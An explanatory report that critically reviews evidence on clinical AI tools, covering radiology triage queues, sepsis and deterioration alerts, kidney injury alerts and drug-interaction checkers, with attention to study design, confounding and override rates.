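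In *Advanced machine learning in action*, a 2018 study of 347 routine head scans, software that looks for bleeds moved 94 scans up the list. Radiologists opened these after a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 for the scans that stayed in the routine queue. However, 34 of the 94 scans showed no bleed, and neither did most of those in the routine queue. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, nevertheless describes the result as a reduction in the time taken to detect bleeds, from 512 minutes to 19. The software's sensitivity was 70%, so it also left about 26 scans with bleeds in the routine queue.

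Newer studies have not settled the question. *Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026) compared 283 patients from June 2020 with 289 from June 2021, when a network of remote radiologists was using a bleed detector. Reports took 26.6 minutes less on average. Radiologists assessed the scans of patients with a bleed 31 minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant, and only 12% of patients had a bleed.

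Reordering alone cannot explain faster reports for everyone, because moving one scan up the queue delays others. Radiologists may have read faster when they saw that the software had found nothing, which would be worrying. Staffing and patient numbers may also have changed between the first summer of the pandemic and the second. Three of the seven authors work for Avicenna.AI, which develops this kind of software.

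Comparisons between the software's speed and the radiologist's can also mislead buyers. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), the software took 12 minutes on average to produce a result and radiologists took 71. Patients still need the radiologist's reading, so the 59-minute difference is not time saved for them.

### Lung clots by day and by night

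The clearest evidence that the benefit depends on the queue comes from the University of Chicago. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared 4,694 scans for suspected lung clots from before the hospital installed a triage tool with 6,558 from after. These are the average times to a first report for patients who had a clot:

| | Before | After | Saved |
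|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (not significant) |

During working hours, a new scan of any type reached these radiologists every 2.2 minutes on average, compared with every 3.2 minutes at other times. A queueing model using these rates predicted that the tool would save 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times, reasonably close to the actual savings. In the model, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would have cut the tool's benefit almost to zero. With one fewer radiologist outside working hours, the tool could have saved nearly an hour during that period, even if slightly fewer scans had come in.

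The study had no control group. The researchers also excluded 5,327 scans, about a third of the original total, because the recorded times put the report before the end of the scan. Staff had entered the scan times by hand. A hospital that wants to run this kind of model on its own data should first check that its recorded times are accurate.

Differences in workload may also explain why earlier studies of lung clots disagree. Thompson and colleagues cite one that found a nonsignificant saving of 7 minutes and another that found a significant saving of 12. The second used software that reordered the list, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve Triage of CT Pulmonary Angiography Exams for Acute PE*. The largest effect was for clots found by chance on scans done for other reasons. In one study, the median time to a report for these clots fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days)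 to 148. But another study of chance findings found no significant change.

### When faster reading speeds up treatment

Strokes caused by a blocked large artery are the best test of reordering the queue, because they have an effective treatment that works better the sooner it is done. In this treatment, called thrombectomy, doctors pass a catheter through a blood vessel, usually from the groin, and pull out the clot.

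*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a cluster-randomized trial at four Houston stroke centers. The centers switched on the software's alerts at staggered dates, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, treatment began 11.2 minutes sooner with the alerts (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The median time from arrival to treatment had been 100 minutes.

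The trial tested image analysis together with a phone app that alerted the whole stroke team and let them view the scan and message each other. Most of the time saved was between the scan and the start of the procedure, when several teams have to prepare, so the messaging may have helped as much as the detection. A hospital that buys only a tool for reordering the radiologist's list should not expect to save the same 11 minutes.

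The trial found no significant difference in how many patients were living independently after 90 days, but it was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than an 11-minute difference could plausibly explain. The researchers had no clear explanation, but noted that fewer patients in the later group had a blocked internal carotid artery, which carries a higher risk of death.

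Studies without randomization tend to report that AI saves more time. A 2024 meta-analysis of eight studies, *Can Artificial Intelligence to Detect Large Vessel Occlusion Improve Patient Care?*, found that treatment began 24.8 minutes sooner with AI. In a Swedish study of 970 patients, *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (2026), the median time from scan to treatment fell from 47 minutes to 35. Stroke centers are always trying to shorten these times, partly because their certification depends on it. Since some of the improvement in a before-and-after study could therefore have happened without the software, the Houston figure is safer to plan with.

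Faster reports do not always lead to faster treatment. In *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, the average time to a report fell from 30.6 to 22 minutes, but the time from arrival to treatment did not change, probably because the stroke team was not waiting for the radiologist's report.

*CATalyze-AI* (2026) followed 265 patients at two hospitals that have to transfer patients elsewhere for thrombectomy. The tool was meant to speed up the transfer decision, but the time from arrival to the transfer request fell by only 2.4 minutes, which was not significant. Treatment began 31 minutes sooner, but most of that gain must have come after the request, during the journey or at the receiving hospital, so it is hard to attribute to a quicker decision.

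Reordering is most likely to change treatment when a scan would otherwise wait for hours and nobody suspects what it shows, such as a bleed in an outpatient. It is unlikely to help when the emergency doctor has already phoned the radiologist, or when the patient is waiting for an operating room. A hospital can use its own records to measure how long a finished scan waits before a radiologist opens it, and how long the patient then waits for treatment. If patients with bleeds wait 10 minutes for the radiologist and another 90 for treatment, reordering can save them at most 10 minutes.

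## Warning of sepsis and deterioration

A sepsis or deterioration alert changes a patient's care only if someone acts on it, so a tool's effect on patients depends on steps that mostly happen outside the software. These alerts have no guaranteed later review like the one in radiology, where a radiologist eventually reads every scan, whether or not the software flagged it.

### From a new measurement to a treated patient

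Suppose the 74-year-old with the urinary infection starts to develop sepsis on the ward one night. With invented times, an alert might lead to treatment like this:

| Time | What happens | How the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | A nurse measures a fast pulse and low blood pressure | Nobody measures them until morning |
| 2:20 | The nurse enters them in the record | The nurse enters them at the end of the round |
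| 3:00 | The software updates his score, which passes the threshold | The score stays below the threshold |
| 3:35 | The nurse opens his record and sees the alert | Nobody opens his record |
| 3:45 | The nurse messages the doctor | The nurse takes it for another false alarm |
| 4:20 | The doctor examines him | The doctor is busy, or dismisses the alert |
| 4:30 | The doctor orders antibiotics | The doctor had already ordered them, so the alert adds nothing |
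| 5:15 | The nurse gives the first dose | The drug has not arrived from the pharmacy |

The man gets his first dose three and a quarter hours after the measurement. Waiting for the software took only 40 minutes of that time, and a better model would not shorten the rest.

Some products show an alert only when a nurse opens the patient's record, while others page someone. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, software at Duke University Hospital updates its deterioration score every 20 minutes and pages the charge nurse of a response team, who gets 8.7 notifications a day.

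An alert can also be correct but come too late to matter, as many from the first Epic Sepsis Model did. Hospitals sometimes choose to delay alerts. At the hospital where Henry and colleagues interviewed clinicians, TREWS sent alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians had asked for that. Waiting makes false alarms less likely but gives clinicians less advance warning.

### Where TREWS lost patients

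TREWS has the best published record of what happens at each step. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers 469,419 patient stays at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between 2018 and 2020. An alert counted as evaluated once a doctor or advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner) had answered it. The researchers later used the records to work out which patients had had sepsis.

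| | Stays with sepsis | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9,805 | 100% |
| TREWS raised an alert | 8,033 | 82% |
| A clinician evaluated the alert | about 7,600 | 78% |
| The clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 55% |

The software missed about 1,800 septic patients. Clinicians never evaluated about 400 correct alerts and evaluated another 2,200 without confirming them, so more cases were lost at sign-off than were missed by the software.

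Some of those 2,200 decisions may have been right at the time, if sepsis developed later, and a doctor who rejects a sepsis diagnosis may still treat the infection. But the researchers also examined a narrower group of septic patients, who went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days, and whose alert a clinician had evaluated within three hours. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of those 2,463 alerts, again 29%.

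Clinician sign-off also removed many false alarms. About 25% of all alerts concerned patients with sepsis, compared with 51% of the alerts that clinicians confirmed. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the correct alerts they evaluated and about a quarter of the incorrect ones. These figures depend on the researchers' criteria for sepsis, which may have missed some real cases, but few studies have measured how well clinicians filter alerts.

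Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked key symptoms, was younger, or was severely ill in other ways. Yet an alert could add most for a patient without the usual symptoms. Clinicians also dismissed more correct alerts in the evening and at night. They were more likely to evaluate a new TREWS alert promptly if they had recently dealt with another one, but less likely to do so after a high volume of alerts in the previous 24 hours.

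Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three. Henry and colleagues say clinicians usually respond to 6% to 45% of alerts from comparable systems. The low volume of alerts probably helped. If all five hospitals used the tool for the full two years, the 31,591 alerts averaged about nine per hospital per day.

### Why faster confirmation is not a test of the tool

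Patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than those whose alert was dismissed or not evaluated in time. A companion study by Adams and colleagues, covered in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for patient differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

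Nobody assigned patients or hospitals to go without TREWS, although Scientific American and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* both call this work a trial. Every patient in the mortality comparison had an alert. The groups differed in what the clinician did next, and clinicians did not respond at random.

A doctor may decide that the 74-year-old has sepsis and order antibiotics before noticing the alert and confirming it. The patient then counts as promptly confirmed and treated early, although the alert changed nothing. Another patient, with heart failure, kidney failure and an atypical infection, may set off an alert that a tired doctor dismisses. If she dies, her death makes slow confirmation look worse, although she was harder to diagnose and save.

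Adjustment helps account for recorded factors such as age and vital signs, but it can't fully account for how obvious the sepsis looked at the bedside or how good the doctor was. The result is consistent with TREWS saving lives, but also with prompt, attentive doctors saving lives and happening to confirm the alerts as well. To distinguish between these explanations, the hospitals would have had to hide the alerts for some randomly chosen patients or wards.

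The FDA cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device on April 30, 2026, according to *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), an entry in the agency's public database. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* identifies the device as TREWS. Suchi Saria, one of the researchers who led the TREWS studies, is affiliated with Bayesian Health.

FDA found the device "substantially equivalent" to the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which was already on the market and also uses machine learning, so the claim that the new device is the "first" needs qualification. The ImmunoScore makes a single prediction after a doctor has ordered a blood culture, while the new device monitors every adult patient continuously. The clinical evidence in FDA's summary concerns accuracy, not deaths. The summary also lists groups in which nobody has validated the device, including children, maternity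 patients and anyone who had surgery in the previous 90 minutes. A buyer should ask how the version on sale differs from the one that Johns Hopkins used before 2020.

### COMPOSER before and after

Another way to judge an alert is to compare a hospital before and after introducing it. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, which studied two San Diego emergency departments that switched on the COMPOSER model in December 2022.

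COMPOSER collects new data every hour and estimates the risk of sepsis over the next four hours. If a patient is too unlike those in its training data, COMPOSER labels the case indeterminate, which cut false alarms by 75% in earlier work. The alert goes to the nurse, who can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment is already under way, or that the nurse will notify the doctor immediately. The software then sends no more alerts about that patient for 8 to 12 hours.

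To prepare, the departments had physicians review the alerts during a silent trial, and the team adjusted the algorithm and the screen in response to staff feedback. The average nurse saw only 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses closed 5.9% of the alerts without answering them, and chose to notify the doctor in more than half.

| | Before | Forecast without the tool | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
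| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

The researchers estimate that COMPOSER reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths among 1,152 patients. But measured mortality fell by 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points, more than half of the estimated benefit, come from a statistical forecast that mortality would have risen without the tool. The forecast is based on earlier trends, the season and the mix of patients. It may be right, since the tool ran from December to April and sepsis tends to be deadlier in winter.

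The improvements in care also look too small to explain the drop in deaths. If the rates apply to all 1,152 patients, about 21 more got antibiotics on time and about 58 more got the full set of care. To prevent 22 deaths, the improved care would have to save about one in three of the patients who received it. Some patients may have benefited from faster treatment that these yes-or-no measures do not capture, but probably not enough to account for the remaining deaths prevented.

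Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites, a hospital that serves many disadvantaged patients. Neither department ran without the tool during the same months, so the drop may have had another cause. The researchers also left out patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so they could not measure any harm from unnecessary antibiotics.

### A large effect for Epic's model

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, reports an even larger benefit for Epic's sepsis model at one health system. The researchers compared 86,884 stays from before clinicians could see the model's output with 14,254 stays in the four months after August 21, 2024. They used the earlier stays to predict outcomes in the later ones if clinicians had not seen the output. Inpatient mortality in the later stays was 1.21%, against an expected 1.82%,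 and 43.5% of patients received antibiotics, against an expected 47.0%.

If true, this would answer two common objections, because doctors would be saving more patients while prescribing fewer antibiotics. But the size of the effect is hard to believe. Mortality was a third lower than expected among all inpatients, most of whom never had sepsis. Even if sepsis played a part in half of all deaths, the alert would have had to prevent two-thirds of those deaths.

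Deaths may have fallen because the patients were different. Sepsis became less common after the launch, and an alert can't stop people from arriving with it. The dates and totals work out to about 195 stays a day before the launch and 111 after it, so the two periods may not cover the same wards or kinds of patient. The later period also ended on December 26, before the worst of winter. Until someone explains the drop in stays, a hospital should not expect a similar reduction in deaths.

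Results from another health system show how much the choice of comparison matters. One site introduced Epic's model together with a staff member who followed up the alerts, and patients there received their first antimicrobial drug 2.87 hours sooner than the site's earlier patients had. But over the same period, sites in the same system that used an older rule-based alert were just as fast.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. If sepsis care was improving anyway, the before-and-after studies among them will tend to overstate the benefit of alerts, and pooling them makes the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

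### The SCREEN trial on 45 Saudi wards

The largest randomized test, SCREEN, evaluated a much simpler tool. Its alert was based on qSOFA, a score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes how the researchers introduced the alert on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals from October 2019. At first, the software recorded alerts on every ward without showing them to anyone. Then, every two months, five more wards began to see the alerts, in random order, until all 45 did. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare wards with and without visible alerts in the same month.

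Among 60,055 patients, electronic sepsis screening reduced the relative risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days by 15% (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). According to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*, patients on screened wards were also more likely to get a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is) and intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert.

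Fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and fewer acquired resistant bacteria. But emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest, new dialysis, and infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, all became more common. More antibiotics and more fluids could plausibly cause some of this harm. The increase in arrest calls is odd in a trial that found fewer deaths, unless staff had become quicker to call for help.

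The 15% reduction is large for such a basic alert. Only 14.6% of patients on screened wards had an alert, so nearly all the benefit must have been among them. If these patients accounted for half of all deaths, the alert would have had to prevent about 30% of their deaths.

The design is also weak here because wards without screening contributed mostly early patients and wards with screening mostly later ones, and the pandemic struck in between. The researchers adjusted for time, but this works less well if the pandemic affected some wards more than others. Alerts were also less common on screened wards (14.6% against 17.6%). Alerts can't prevent a patient from triggering the first one, so either the patients or the way nurses recorded vital signs must have differed.

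SCREEN is nevertheless the strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives on ordinary wards. It compared screening with no screening, so it applies best to hospitals that don't yet screen for sepsis. An English ward that already reviews patients with a NEWS2 score of 5 has less to gain. The trial also doesn't support paying more for a machine-learned alert, since the tool it tested uses three bedside observations and no model.

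### Better care with the same mortality

Another trial, at a large referral hospital in 2020 and 2021, tested reminders to complete sepsis care. Patients entered the trial only after a clinician had acknowledged an alert and agreed that sepsis was likely. If an item of recommended care was still missing within an hour of its deadline, the software paged the responsible clinician. The hospital switched these pages on and off every seven days and compared the weeks with and without them.

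| | Pages on (670 patients) | Pages off (707 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| All recommended care ordered on time | 29.6% | 21.1% |
| All recommended care delivered on time | 22.7% | 17.1% |
| Died within 28 days | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| Antibiotics stopped within 48 hours | 35.1% | 33.4% |
| All cultures negative | 69.0% | 68.2% |

The pages improved care, but more than three-quarters of patients still did not get complete care on time. The trial's 1,377 patients were too few for the mortality result to show whether the extra care saved lives. If complete care lowers a patient's risk of death from 8% to 6%, for example, then raising the share of patients who get it by 5.6 percentage points, as the pages did, would prevent about one death per 900 patients.

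The last two rows of the table give reason to be cautious about the diagnosis. Doctors had agreed that these patients probably had sepsis, yet they stopped antibiotics within two days in about a third of cases, and two-thirds of the patients had no bacteria in any culture. Negative cultures do not rule out sepsis, but some of these patients probably never had it, so no reminder could have helped them.

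A more recent cluster-randomized trial had a similar result. A language model reviewed sepsis records so that clinicians could get quick feedback on their care. Compliance improved, most of all for a fluid requirement that depends heavily on documentation, where failures fell from 13.2% to 1.7%. Part of the gain may have been better charting. Thirty-day mortality did not differ significantly.

### Randomized trials of machine-learned alerts

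The 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learned sepsis alerts measured effects on care or patients rather than accuracy alone. The TREWS and COMPOSER studies reported a significant benefit in patient outcomes, but the third, a cluster-randomized trial at a Thai hospital, did not.

In the Thai trial, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with 60.1% when they did not. The median time to antibiotics fell from 50 to 46 minutes. The hospital already gave antibiotics quickly, so the alert could save little time.

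Epic's model had more room to help at a US emergency department where antibiotics took a median of three hours. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study there that randomly assigned 598 patients with sepsis to standard care or to care with the alert. With the alert, the median time to antibiotics fell to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.

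This study is better evidence for Epic's model than the 2026 preprint, despite having far fewer patients. But the software also notified a pharmacist automatically, so the study does not show whether a hospital would benefit from the flag alone. A gain of 1.6 days also seems large for antibiotics given 42 minutes sooner, and it comes from a single center.

A randomized trial outside sepsis, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, shows more clearly that machine-learned warnings can prevent deaths. Software warned doctors about patients whose electrocardiogram suggested a high risk of dying. Those patients received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of cardiac causes, compared with 2.4% of similar patients whose doctors got no warning. The confidence interval for the reduction is very wide, from 44% to 99%, because so few patients died of cardiac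 causes. An electrocardiogram may also contain signs of danger that doctors overlook, whereas a sepsis model mostly uses numbers that staff have just entered.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial at several hospitals in South Korea. The first author works for VUNO, a medical AI company, but random assignment will at least protect the comparison from many of the problems of before-and-after studies.

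### Calling the rapid response team automatically

All the sepsis tools described so far rely on a clinician responsible for the patient to act. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, took a different approach with the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that the software recalculates every 15 minutes. When a patient reaches the highest-risk category, it notifies the rapid response team directly. Nahass and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of the group's hospitals and published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) gives these figures:

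| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a rapid response team activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths in the hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly, so the extra visits did not simply fill intensive care beds.

The raw figures show a 24% reduction in the odds of death. Adjusting for differences in risk lowered this to 18%, so part of the apparent gain came from the patients being less sick. That may account for more of the gain too, because the score depends on what nurses record, and nurses may record more if they know the score can trigger a team response. More patients with a brief abnormal reading would then count as high-risk, and the death rate in the high-risk group would fall even if nobody's care changed.

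In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, Xi (2026) attributes the benefit to the combination of notifications, staff training and alerts added to the record, although the title mentions only the notifications. The size of the benefit supports this explanation. An 18% reduction in odds would lower mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk stays, but only 122 more stays per 1,000 involved a team activation. If the additional activations alone were responsible, more than one in four would have saved a life, which is implausibly high.

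Automatic notification probably moved sign-off from staff at the bedside to a team that assesses such patients every day. A ward nurse who is worried about a patient may hesitate to call the team, perhaps because a doctor has just said the patient is fine or because the last call was a false alarm. Automatic notification doesn't depend on the nurse making that call. The team heard about patients in the highest-risk category automatically, yet 62.5% of high-risk stays after the change had no activation. Presumably, someone looked at many of those patients, or at their records, and decided that a full response was unnecessary.

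That arrangement takes staff time. Activations among these patients rose by nearly half, and a team that is busy with one patient can't respond to another. A hospital should count how many notifications its score would have produced last month before it commits the team to answering them.

An earlier study, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), used the same score for 9,938 patients at one academic center. An alert prompted the nurse and the physician to review the patient together, and they made the decision. The researchers compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally sick, so this method is stronger than comparing one year with the next. The alert reduced by 10.4 percentage points the share of patients who had a rapid response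 call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

More team calls were part of the success in New Jersey, while fewer calls counted as success at the academic center. Both views can be right, because the team isn't needed if the nurse and doctor deal with a problem early, but should come sooner if they don't. Fewer calls could also mean that ward staff didn't call the team for patients who needed more help. A hospital that uses the number of team calls to measure its alert should decide beforehand whether it wants more or fewer, and look at deaths and arrests separately.

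### Kidney alerts and higher mortality

A trial that Wilson and colleagues published in *The BMJ* in 2021 suggests that an alert may do harm even when clinicians are free to ignore it. The trial included 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that shows up as a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The patients were at six hospitals in one US health system. For half of them, chosen at random, clinicians saw a pop-up about the kidney injury when they opened the record.

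Overall, the alert made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. These hospitals had only 765 patients in the trial, so the difference is roughly 27 deaths.

Nobody knows why. The alerts led to some changes in care, but those the researchers measured did not explain the deaths. The result may be due to chance, since a trial that examines several subgroups may well find a bad result in one of them, though a gap this large would be unusual. The alert may also have prompted the wrong treatment, because kidney injury has many causes that need different treatments. Intravenous fluids, for example, help a dehydrated patient but can harm one with heart failure. A teaching hospital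 has more junior doctors on the wards to identify the cause, while a smaller hospital may have one doctor covering many patients at night. This explanation is plausible but untested.

Later trials gave clinicians more specific advice. In 2023, Wilson's group reported on alerts that named a drug the patient was taking and warned that it might be harming the kidneys. Among 5,060 patients, clinicians stopped such a drug within a day in 61.1% of cases with the alert and 55.9% without it. Death, dialysis or worsening kidney injury occurred in 23.1% of cases with the alert and 25.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

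A 2024 trial by Aklilu and colleagues went further by having a physician and a pharmacist write recommendations for all 4,003 patients. The treating clinicians received them for only half. Outcomes were no better in that half, where 19.8% of patients died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 18.4% in the other half. Within a day, clinicians had taken 34% of the recommended actions when they received the recommendations and 24% when they did not.

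## Checking for drug interactions

A conventional interaction checker looks up pairs of drugs in a list. Unlike triage tools and sepsis alerts, it doesn't estimate what is likely to happen to the patient, so a warning can be right about the drugs but useless for the patient taking them.

### One lookup for every pair

When the doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the 74-year-old on warfarin, the software first matches the order to its active ingredients, because companies sell the same drug under several names. It then checks the order against each drug on his current list. If he takes nine drugs, it looks up nine pairs in a database that a publisher's staff compile from drug labels and research. An entry usually gives the severity of the interaction, the harm it may cause and advice. The hospital chooses which severity grades trigger an alert that interrupts the doctor.

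Lexicomp, one of the databases used in *Potentially Clinically Relevant Drug–Drug Interactions in Oncology Patients Receiving Chronic Opioid Therapy*, grades each drug pair A (no known interaction), B (no action needed), C (monitor the patient), D (consider changing the treatment) or X (avoid the combination).

Taking warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole clearly deserves a warning. According to *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, the antibiotic slows an enzyme that breaks down warfarin and may also disrupt gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the blood needs to clot. The review cites a study of older patients on warfarin, in which the odds of bleeding in the upper gut were 2.8 times as high with this antibiotic as with amoxicillin or ampicillin. Comparing antibiotics was sensible because an infection can itself strengthen warfarin's effect.

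A basic lookup uses only drug names, so it would give the same warning for both of these invented patients. The INR is a blood test that shows how strongly warfarin is acting. The usual target is 2 to 3, and higher values mean a greater risk of bleeding.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic course | 3 days, low dose | 14 days, high dose |
| Kidney function | Normal | Poor, so the antibiotic builds up |
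| Latest INR | 2.1, yesterday | 3.4, three weeks ago |
| Warfarin dose | Reduced during the course | Unchanged |
| Next INR test | Booked for day 3 | None booked |

The warning does not distinguish the first patient, whose doctor has already dealt with the problem, from the second, who could bleed.

Other interactions can depend on the timing or route of the drugs. Calcium can reduce the absorption of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, if the patient takes the two too close together (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019, *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*). A checker that matches only ingredients may warn about an eye drop or a skin cream that barely reaches the bloodstream.

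### Why databases disagree

Two hospitals can also get different warnings for the same patient, because database publishers disagree about which drug pairs to list. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*, found 8.6 million pairs of drug products across three databases. Only 5% of the pairs appeared in all three, and 79% appeared in just one. On the same prescriptions, First Databank would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145.

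The three databases largely overlapped on the interactions most likely to hurt someone but differed in how many others they included. All three covered at least 99.8% of the alerts that a US government list of highly significant interactions would have produced. A hospital using Micromedex would have had nearly six times as many alerts as one using First Databank, and few of the extra alerts would have involved pairs on the government's list. These counts are nine years old, so a buyer should run a month of its own prescriptions through each database on offer.

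A newer comparison found more disagreement about severity. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. Each included a drug that prevents clots, and patients took an average of nine drugs. Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com had 107 interacting pairs in common but gave the same severity for only 39. Micromedex rated the interaction between the blood thinner apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac as major, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor. "Minor" looks too low for diclofenac tablets, which can cause stomach bleeding on their own, though it might suit a gel.

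Shareef and colleagues suggest that publishers judge evidence and clinical importance differently and update their databases at different times. *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* found similar disagreement over a group of antidepressants and adds that publishers may define an interaction differently. One may list a pair because of a single case report, while another waits for a study in patients. Publishers may also worry more about being blamed for a missing warning than about complaints over an unnecessary one.

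In the study from the Emirates, most entries recommended only monitoring (66% in Micromedex, 71% in Lexicomp and 81% in Drugs.com). Between 1% and 7% advised against the combination. The right response to most interaction warnings is therefore to go ahead with the order and monitor the patient, which the software records as an override.

### What an override rate can hide

Prescribers override about four in five interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. A high override rate may therefore mean that prescribers are sensibly dismissing poor alerts or ignoring good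 ones. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

Wright and colleagues collected 3.1 million drug interaction alerts from ten US health care organizations in 2016. Prescribers overrode 91% of them and chose a reason from a list for about two million of those overrides.

| Type of reason | Share of reasons given |
|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% |
| Not clinically significant | 20% |
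| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% |
| Patient tolerated it before | 6% |
| Dose adjusted | 5% |
| Nothing to do with interactions | 4% |
| Someone else's responsibility | 3% |
| Other | 4% |

One organization supplied two-thirds of the reasons, so the shares mostly describe its prescribers and its list of options.

When a doctor overrides an alert with the reason "will monitor", the software usually does nothing to help them do it. Five of the ten organizations offered reasons of this kind. Only one of the ten let doctors order precautions from the alert itself, and only for a few interactions. Otherwise, doctors had to order the blood test separately. A hospital can check how well its doctors follow through by counting how often an INR test follows within a few days of a warfarin override with this reason.

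The reasons that pass responsibility to someone else are rarer but more worrying. A prescriber could choose "defer to pharmacist", but the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist. Each could then assume the other had checked, and the order would go through without a real sign-off from either.

Some of the reasons prescribers gave for overriding alerts are unreliable. Seven organizations offered reasons unrelated to interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", and prescribers chose them about 85,000 times. In about 12,000 other cases, the prescriber agreed with the alert, for example by promising to stop the other drug, but the software still counted an override.

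### How reviewers judge an override

Judging whether an override was appropriate requires reading the patient's record. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) did this at an academic health center that had recently installed a new record system. They studied a year of alerts for high-priority interactions, including a small group so dangerous that the center had previously made them hard stops. The reviewers set criteria for an appropriate override in advance so that they would not judge each decision by how the patient fared. Such criteria may include whether the patient had tolerated the drug before.

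| | Highest severity | Other high priority |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in the year | 193 | 15,125 |
| Override rate | 87.3% | 95.8% |
| Overrides reviewed | 193 | 371 |
| Judged appropriate | 0.5% | 68.7% |

Prescribers were right to override only one of the 193 highest-severity alerts. For the other alerts, they were right about two times in three.

Overall, 45.4% of the overrides reviewed in the study were appropriate. The reviewers examined every override in the first group but only about one in 41 in the second, so the highest-severity alerts count far more in that figure than they did in the center's daily work. If the sample was typical, about 68% of the year's overrides were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found almost the same share, 68.2%, in primary care practices, even though it reviewed only the 62 prescribers who overrode most often.

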